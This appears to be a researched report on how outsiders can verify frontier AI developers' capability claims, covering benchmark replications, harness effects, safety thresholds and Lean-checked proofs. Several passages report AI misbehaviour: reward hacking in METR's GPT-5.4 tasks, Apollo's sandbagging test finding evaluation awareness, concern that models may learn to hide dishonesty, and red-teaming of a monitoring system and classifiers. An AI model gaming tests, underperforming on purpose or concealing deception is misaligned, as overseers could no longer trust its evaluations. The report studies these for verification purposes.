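# Independent researchers as verifiers of frontier AI developers' capability claims

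## Capability claims and the people who could check them

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train AI models that are among the most capable of the day. They make capability claims, statements about what a model can or cannot do, in launch posts, research papers and system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some of these claims are advertising, but others affect which protections a model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety policy that defines dangerous levels of ability in advance and calls for stronger protections once a model reaches them. Each company decides whether a model has reached these levels, even though it also wants to sell that model.

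Outsiders already do some of the testing, but developers do most of it themselves. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, that it ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in a 2025 Transformer article, *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, that the companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". Academics, non-profit evaluators and safety researchers might assess some of the results instead. It is unclear whether they can check a developer's self-assessment, and whether doing so requires the developer to announce publicly when a model reaches a given capability level.

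### Four kinds of claim

The simplest capability claim is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, reported that the company's model Astra had scored 100% on it. OpenAI did not entirely trust the score because of possible contamination, meaning that the test questions may have been in the model's training data. It therefore built an internal test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. This leaves outsiders with a public test whose perfect score OpenAI itself doubts and a newer test that belongs to OpenAI.

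Some capability claims are about a finished piece of work. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that software can check line by line. Anyone who has the resulting file can run the checking software without access to the model and without trusting Anthropic. But they can't use the file to verify the 30-hour figure, because it doesn't show how long the work took or how much people helped.

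Other capability claims are judgements about thresholds, the measurable lines in a developer's safety policy where a dangerous level of ability begins. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. No single test settles such a question, so people inside the company weigh many results against each other, and a different group might weigh them differently.

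Estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's own research may be the hardest to check from outside. Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite the figure as a sign that companies can share such summary numbers without revealing sensitive details. That may be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the measurement, because they have no access to the staff, their tasks or the baseline. A fourfold gain in productivity also does not necessarily make research four times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

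### Verification, evaluation and audit

People use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterizes an AI system or the organization that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims so that others can rely on the organization's information or its compliance with a standard. Its definition of a frontier AI audit also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information.

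A researcher who runs ExploitBench on Astra with the same tools and settings, and also gets 100%, has verified OpenAI's claim of a perfect score. A researcher who gives Astra a new set of flaws to find out how good it is has evaluated the model, and could have done so even if OpenAI had claimed nothing. An auditor would ask for the training data to see whether it included the test questions, read the logs of the original run, and check whether OpenAI applied the protections that its policy requires at that level of ability.

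Successful verification can therefore reveal very little about a model's capability. If Astra had memorized the answers, an honest rerun would still confirm the 100%. A confirmed score also covers only what was tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes this a rule for the private bodies it proposes: a finding applies only for the stated uses and conditions, and nobody should extend it to a developer or model family in general. Astra's published results apply narrowly, since OpenAI noted that they came from a version with special cybersecurity access, not the configuration ordinary customers get.

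### Who the outsiders are

Most people who test frontier models have the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues found that the typical evaluator uses an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back but doesn't show what happens in between. Academics normally have only this access. They have expertise in research methods and reputations to protect, and they can compare a released model's behavior with its system card, but they cannot inspect training data or unreleased models.

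Unaffiliated users have the same materials and fewer constraints. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads system cards at length, published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2. Under a heading that began "We Are Being Gaslit Here", he disputed the company's judgement on the risks of the model acting autonomously. He could do this using the public document, but he couldn't check the company's records to find out who was right.

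A few non-profit evaluators have more access. METR, an organization in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, which reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. This is vetted access, in which a developer lets chosen outsiders use unreleased models or read confidential information on agreed terms. Such access can extend well beyond the model. For example, Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

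The two main government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested models before release. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests, then strengthened the filters using the bypasses the testers found. Brundage and colleagues report that in a few cases government testers have also seen internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

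Hired auditors are the newest group. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The kind of auditor Brundage and colleagues have in mind would read training and governance records, learn how the company divides its computing power, and interview staff. It is far from certain that the new auditors will get all that access. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), noted that the accord behind the deadline is nonbinding.

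### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

In October 2024, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published in Time, made an influential call for developers to announce dangerous abilities as they find them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote it soon after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Kokotajlo had supported the bill and Ball had criticized it, but they agreed about transparency.

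Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and policy, and left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign exit papers that would have stopped him from criticizing it, although this put his vested shares at risk. OpenAI later changed its policy, and he kept the shares. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which a leading company uses its best models to do its own research.

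The first of their four measures matters most for outside checking. A developer would inform the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability. The developer's own safety plan would define what counts as major, so each developer would have to publish one. The developer would disclose only that the model had the capability, and could keep private how it got there. The announcement might go through the US government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), in which case the developer could stay anonymous. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the proposal, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which sorted its models into AI Safety Levels and was then at level 2. If Anthropic saw a model at level 3 for the first time and was convinced of the result, it would have to tell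 the public.

The other three measures would provide information that an announcement alone leaves out. Developers would publish the documents that set out how a model should behave. They would also publish safety cases, which are written arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive passages removed. The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public and the scientific community to read and respond to the safety cases, which would not need a regulator's approval.

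Their stated reason was largely democratic. The public cannot deliberate about AI policy if even specialists do not know what the companies are building, and keeping a very powerful system secret would give a few people too much power. On the podcast, Kokotajlo also gave a more technical reason. If a company catches its model being dishonest and trains it until nobody detects any more dishonesty, the model may have become honest, or it may have become better at hiding its dishonesty. He had discussed worries like this with colleagues in the OpenAI cafeteria, where some took them seriously and others dismissed them. He wanted independent experts to join these discussions because he thought people racing to market would talk themselves into accepting too much risk.

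The scheme leaves several gaps for outsiders who want to check a claim. The developer applies its own criteria, so it has to make an announcement only when it decides that a model has crossed the threshold. A judgement that a model has *not* crossed it, like Anthropic's on CB-2, would not trigger an announcement. If the developer stays anonymous, outsiders learn of the claim but not whom to ask about it. None of the four measures gives outsiders access to the model. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked why outsiders should not go in and look, Kokotajlo fully supported the idea. Ball did not rule it out, but he expected government to do the job badly and preferred private evaluators such as METR. He also thought that the companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions away from them.

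### Why the timing matters

The timing of disclosure matters because a capability claim and the model it describes do not always reach the public together. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two internal models that Anthropic covered in its August 2026 risk report, a written argument about how much danger its models pose. One was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic meant to keep it for internal use only.

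*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but companies would have a commercial reason to keep their best research models to themselves, since doing so may help them pull ahead of rivals.

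Such a model can have significant effects before any customer uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release. When a company's best system helps build the next one, choices that no outsider can examine shape what the public eventually gets. The public usually learns about a released model's abilities at launch or soon after, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way.

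Astra is a real case of early disclosure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Park's *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that the system card followed two days later. The public therefore had almost four weeks' notice, roughly what Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for, and OpenAI also gave its name.

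### What a checker needs

During those four weeks, the public knew that OpenAI suspected a Critical capability, but few people could test for it. The August post defined the threshold and listed new security measures but included no scores. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" on testing, but academics who thought it had overestimated or underestimated the capability had to wait to check.

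Researchers need more than knowledge of a claim to check it, but they cannot ask to test a model they have never heard of. Public disclosure informs every potential checker at once, which is the strongest part of the case that Kokotajlo and Ball made. The *AI 2027* team later extended that case in a wider transparency plan. Private disclosure to METR or a government institute informs only that organization. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require some reporting on internal use, but partly through private reports to regulators, which academics cannot read.

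A checker also needs access to the model or the evidence, and how much depends on the claim. A proof file is enough to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while checking the fourfold productivity figure would take staff records and probably interviews. Brundage and colleagues argue that "public transparency alone cannot close this gap", because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. If they are right, developers cannot publish everything, and doing so would not be enough anyway, so somebody will have to check from inside the company. Ball is among the paper's many authors, though authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it.

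Finally, a checker must be free to report the result, including an unwelcome one. The outsiders with the deepest access are often the least free to do so. They usually work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. These evaluators also depend on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They may need permission to publish the kind of complaint Mowshowitz made freely when he wrote that he was being gaslit.

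## Repeating benchmark tests on released models

Once a developer releases a model, anyone who can pay for access can run the same benchmark and publish the result, even if it embarrasses the developer. Testers don't need the developer's help, although its terms of use may expose them to legal risk for some kinds of test. Replications since 2024 have shown that several advertised scores did not match the performance of the product on sale. But testers often can't find out why their score differs from the developer's.

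### From model to score

Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of a few hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the procedure in enough detail for someone else to copy most of it.

The tester first has to choose an exact model version and reasoning setting, because a company may sell several versions under one name and let customers choose how long the model reasons before it answers. One of Epoch's examples is o4-mini-2025-04-16 with high reasoning effort, which specifies the model, its date and the setting.

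A benchmark result also depends on the harness, meaning the tools, prompts, memory and computing budget around the model. Epoch gives every model the same written instructions and a tool that runs Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. The model can use up to a million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, on each problem. If it reaches 660,000 tokens without answering, it must submit an answer in its next message. A developer that allowed ten million tokens, or let the model try several times and kept its most common answer, would be running a different test even if it used the same questions.

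The model answers each problem by submitting a short program that returns the solution. The score is the share of problems solved, with no partial credit. Epoch publishes its code and the logs for the few public problems, so others can check the replication for mistakes.

Scoring is harder when a model works through a long task on a computer, because the model may find a shortcut that earns the points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, the Berkeley evaluator. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the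 estimate to about 6 hours. A researcher who repeated the test and trusted the automatic scoring would have reported a figure about twice as high.

### Telling a real gap from luck

The last step is to compare the new score with the developer's. Two honest runs will rarely agree exactly, so the tester needs to know how much disagreement to expect. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

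√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far the score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited number of similar questions. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Halving that to 2.5 points takes four times as many questions, or 400.

To compare two separate runs, the tester squares their standard errors, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the scores differ by less than about twice the result, the difference may well be due to chance. Chance alone produces a larger difference about one time in twenty.

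The comparison assumes that the questions in the two runs were drawn independently. If both runs used the same questions, the luck of which questions were chosen affected both scores, so a gap between them is stronger evidence of a real difference than the calculation indicates. The formula also leaves out every problem that more questions wouldn't fix, such as a wrong answer key or a weak harness.

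### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known replication of this kind involved OpenAI's o3 model, though the scores are now out of date. OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models had solved no more than 2% of the problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the launch that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let it use a great deal of computing power while answering.

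Outsiders had to wait about four months to test the version of o3 on sale. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and Epoch published its own results on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch's figure was about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's explanation that OpenAI might have used a November 2024 edition with 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290 problems from February 2025. The second count matches Our World in Data (2026), which lists 300 problems in the main set, ten of them public. With these counts, the standard error is 3.2 points for OpenAI's 25% and 1.8 points for Epoch's 10%, so the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, and chance alone would produce one so large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

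An earlier gap, for the smaller OpenAI model o3-mini, was bigger. OpenAI wrote that with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it solved only 11% with Epoch's harness. Even if each run had used just 100 problems, a gap of 21 points would be almost four standard errors.

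The distribution of correct answers across difficulty tiers also differed. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier of problems, not far below its overall score. Epoch found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two, although it used medium reasoning effort. The choice of harness may therefore affect which problems a model can solve as well as how many.

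### Why the o3 scores differed

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, wrote that the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use.

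The choice of problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later 290-problem edition kept all 180, a model that solved the same 45 would have scored 15.5% even if it failed every new problem. Epoch had made ten problems public and left them out of the later edition. If all ten were among the 45, the minimum would still be about 12%. For o3 to score 10%, Epoch would have had to drop or rewrite some of the other problems it had solved, and o3 would have had to fail nearly all the new ones.

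Computing power is a better explanation. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as reporting that o3 scored 75.7% on the foundation's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, within a spending limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much computing, the same system scored 87.5% on the same questions.

OpenAI had also published a lower figure for o3 in December, which matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana. Both December figures came from OpenAI's own tests before the release, so the company had already seen a gap about as large as the one Epoch later found. This makes the most likely explanation that the high score depended on much more computing, perhaps with a better harness, and that changes to the model mattered less. Outsiders can't confirm this because they never had the December version.

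OpenAI's chart set 25.2% beside 2.0% for the previous best model, and a reader could easily take the difference as the improvement a customer would get. Epoch's replication corrected that impression four months later. It did not show that OpenAI had invented its 25%. Chen had mentioned the heavy use of computing, and the lower number was already public.

### Who owned the questions

Epoch was independent of OpenAI in that it ran its own tests and published an unwelcome result, but OpenAI had also paid it to write the benchmark. Epoch disclosed this on the day OpenAI announced o3, in a footnote to the fifth revision of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems hadn't known about the funding.

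Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An academic who doubted both o3 scores therefore couldn't get the private problems from Epoch to run a third test without OpenAI's permission.

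Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. However, the contract had never barred Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more systematically.

The obvious worry was contamination. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set. Epoch's later figure of 10% is mildly reassuring, because a model that had memorized the answers should have done well in Epoch's harness too. But it doesn't rule out contamination in the December version.

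Testers can use a held-out set to compare the model's score on problems whose solutions the developer has seen with its score on problems whose solutions it hasn't. A much lower score on the held-out problems suggests memorization. Fifty problems is a small sample for this purpose. If a model could solve 25% of both groups without having seen any solutions, the difference between its scores on 250 exposed problems and 50 held-out ones would have a standard error of 6.7 points. Contamination would have to raise the score on the exposed problems by more than 13 points to stand out clearly from chance. OpenAI also had the text of the 50 problems, so its staff could in principle have worked out the answers themselves.

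Epoch AI has since tried a different arrangement for a newer *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved problems, offering companies paid access to the programs that check solutions. It promises to grant access on equal terms and never exclusively, so that no single customer gets an advantage. Epoch still depends on money from the companies it tests.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose, but their order stayed similar. OpenAI and Epoch had used the uncorrected benchmark when their scores for o3 differed by 15 points, and even a perfect replication would have reproduced its errors.

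### The wrong Llama on the leaderboard

Version differences can be more misleading when a company picks the version to suit the test. The website LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a request and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena rank for one of them, Maverick. That rank belonged to an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that developers couldn't download. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted to promoting scores for a version that differed from the one it gave developers. LMArena later ranked the released version far lower.

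Anyone comparing the two versions could see that they behaved differently, but visitors to LMArena couldn't see how many other versions Meta had tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants Meta had tested there before the launch. They found that the site let a handful of companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result.

Choosing the best result raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good models, the highest scorer would land, on average, about two standard errors above its true level. Meta's variants surely differed in quality, so some of the gain may have been real. Retesting the released model removes this bias because the company didn't use the new votes to choose it. But this takes many votes, which a lone researcher can't easily collect without a site like LMArena.

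### The same model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the current benchmark from ARC Prize, shows how much the harness alone can matter. It puts a model into simple turn-based games with no instructions. The model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes for the GPT-5.6 Sol model. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long session so the model can continue without losing important information. The Decoder reported that Sol scored 38.3% with these changes, above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI had not used the official test environment, so the two scores came from different harnesses.

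ARC Prize then ran both kinds of test itself when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These were the scores and the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
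|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

OpenAI's launch figure for Astra was 99.9%. An outsider who repeated the test with the standard harness and high reasoning effort would have got 54.8%, and might have accused the company of exaggerating by 45 points, although both figures are correct. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

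The most misleading comparison was with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many outlets set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra's best was 62.7%. That was still an enormous improvement, but much smaller than the headlines implied. Constantin acknowledged that her own publication had run the comparison. She also reported that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, so a replicator should note the date of the figure they are checking.

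The gap between the adapted and standard harness scores remained in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) pointed out that it had needed the adapted harness. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz. Since September, the adapted score had risen by only a tenth of a point because it was already near 100%, while the standard score had risen by nearly eight points. The standard harness was therefore better for measuring progress, even though it understated the model's ability.

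Chollet accepts that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he told The Decoder that he could live with this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That seems right for a foundation that can afford to run both. The four standard runs in the table cost about $152,000 in total, more than many academics could spend on checking one company's claim.

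### Which harness to use

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI advises outside testers to choose the harness according to the claim they are testing. To find out what a model can do at its best, testers should use the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and can use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. Reports should give the settings, the budget and the checks for distorted results.

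The token budget matters a lot in cybersecurity tests, where a model can keep trying until something works. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the model was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI says testers should describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attack that works one time in twenty may still be useful to a criminal who can pay for twenty attempts.

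OpenAI's advice to use stronger harnesses is sound, even though they give the company better numbers for its launch posts. They also make a model look more dangerous, and a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards would prefer its testers to use weak ones. The advice is hard for outsiders to follow because OpenAI knows best how to get the most out of its own models. It says it shares specific guidance with evaluators and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. This helps, but it also makes testers depend on the company's software and instructions.

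If OpenAI says that a model can solve a problem and outsiders also get it to do so, they have confirmed the claim. If they can't, the company may have exaggerated, or the outsiders may have used a poor harness. When a company claims that a model *can't* do something dangerous, a single outsider who gets the model to do it refutes the claim, but failed attempts, however many, only make it more plausible. Cheap, open testing by many people is therefore particularly good at catching underestimates of danger, provided that the model is available and the company's filters don't block the test.

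Those filters may make a released model refuse some questions on a cybersecurity or biology test, which lowers its score without showing that it lacks the ability. OpenAI wants testers to report how many answers they lost to refusals. But a tester with an ordinary account usually can't turn the filters off, so they measure the product rather than the underlying model's full ability.

Ordinary customers also cannot easily tell whether a model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research, a safety organization, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs that it suspected an evaluation in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI had given Apollo access to the reasoning for this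 purpose, and someone who saw only the answers would have missed those signs.

### Where replication stops

Without vetted access, outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model until the company releases it. In the o3 case this delayed them by about four months, and they may never be able to test a model that the company keeps internal.

Rerunning the same questions also can't expose contamination, which occurs when test material was in the model's training data. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written questions and checking whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it. But a tester who uses the API has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so private questions may not stay private unless the developer agrees not to keep or use them.

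Saturation is now the most pressing limit on repeat testing of the top models. When o3 appeared, a score of 25% on FrontierMath was surprisingly high. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on Tier 4. The corrected Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so Astra missed about one. Replicators could confirm the 98% score, but they couldn't use the test to tell whether the next model is slightly or vastly better.

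METR has a similar difficulty with long tasks. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). That was twice as many long tasks as before, but if a model completes half of them, its success rate still has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. To keep up, testers must keep writing longer tasks, and paying people to complete week-long tasks for comparison is slow and expensive.

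*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covered publicly available models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that call for judgement. One of the judgement tasks required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff rated the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that they considered none of them useful.

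Tasks like that leave room for models to improve, but they are much harder to replicate. Another group could give the same models the same instructions and then disagree with METR about which designs were useful. There is no answer key, and the formula for the standard error does not account for differences between judges. So the abilities that matter most for claims about AI research are among the hardest to check by rerunning a test.

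One way to avoid both saturation and contamination is to test models on mathematics problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from those the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, and a model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Each problem is written in Lean, a language that lets software check the proof. A model can't have memorized a solution that doesn't exist yet, but once someone publishes one, that problem is no longer a clean test for later models.

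## Checking published proofs, discoveries and safety reports

Readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing anything about the AI model that wrote it. They don't need access to the model, or the developer's harness or budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published important results from models that ordinary customers couldn't use, and outsiders could still check much of the work. Safety reports are also public, but most describe tests that readers can't repeat.

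### What a Lean check settles

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and sometimes inconclusive. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees spent years checking his proof and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. He then led a project to formalize the proof so that a computer could check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years.

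AI has greatly reduced the work of formalizing proofs. According to Hales, Anthropic's first formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September 2026, took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code in Lean, the most popular proof-checking language among mathematicians.

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem, written as code, and a proof of it. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the statement means what its author intended.

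Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though its checker would reject any attempted proof.

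An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The theorem would then be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Some statements are easy to inspect because they are short and leave little room for hidden mistakes. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from mathlib, Lean's expert-maintained standard library.

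Other theorem statements are almost as hard to check as a proof. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that they were right. That makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem impossible to prove.

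Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof was available for anyone to check, but Buzzard, a leading expert, needed the company's help to do it. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines, he put them in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

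A careful checker also has Lean list the proof's assumptions, because an author can leave a gap behind a placeholder or add a convenient axiom. Lean had a soundness bug this year, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Checking the same proof with separately written software reduces that risk. These problems don't make Lean unreliable, but a proof described as "checked in Lean" still needs a short investigation, particularly when an AI model wrote the file.

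### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

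About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI wrote in its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

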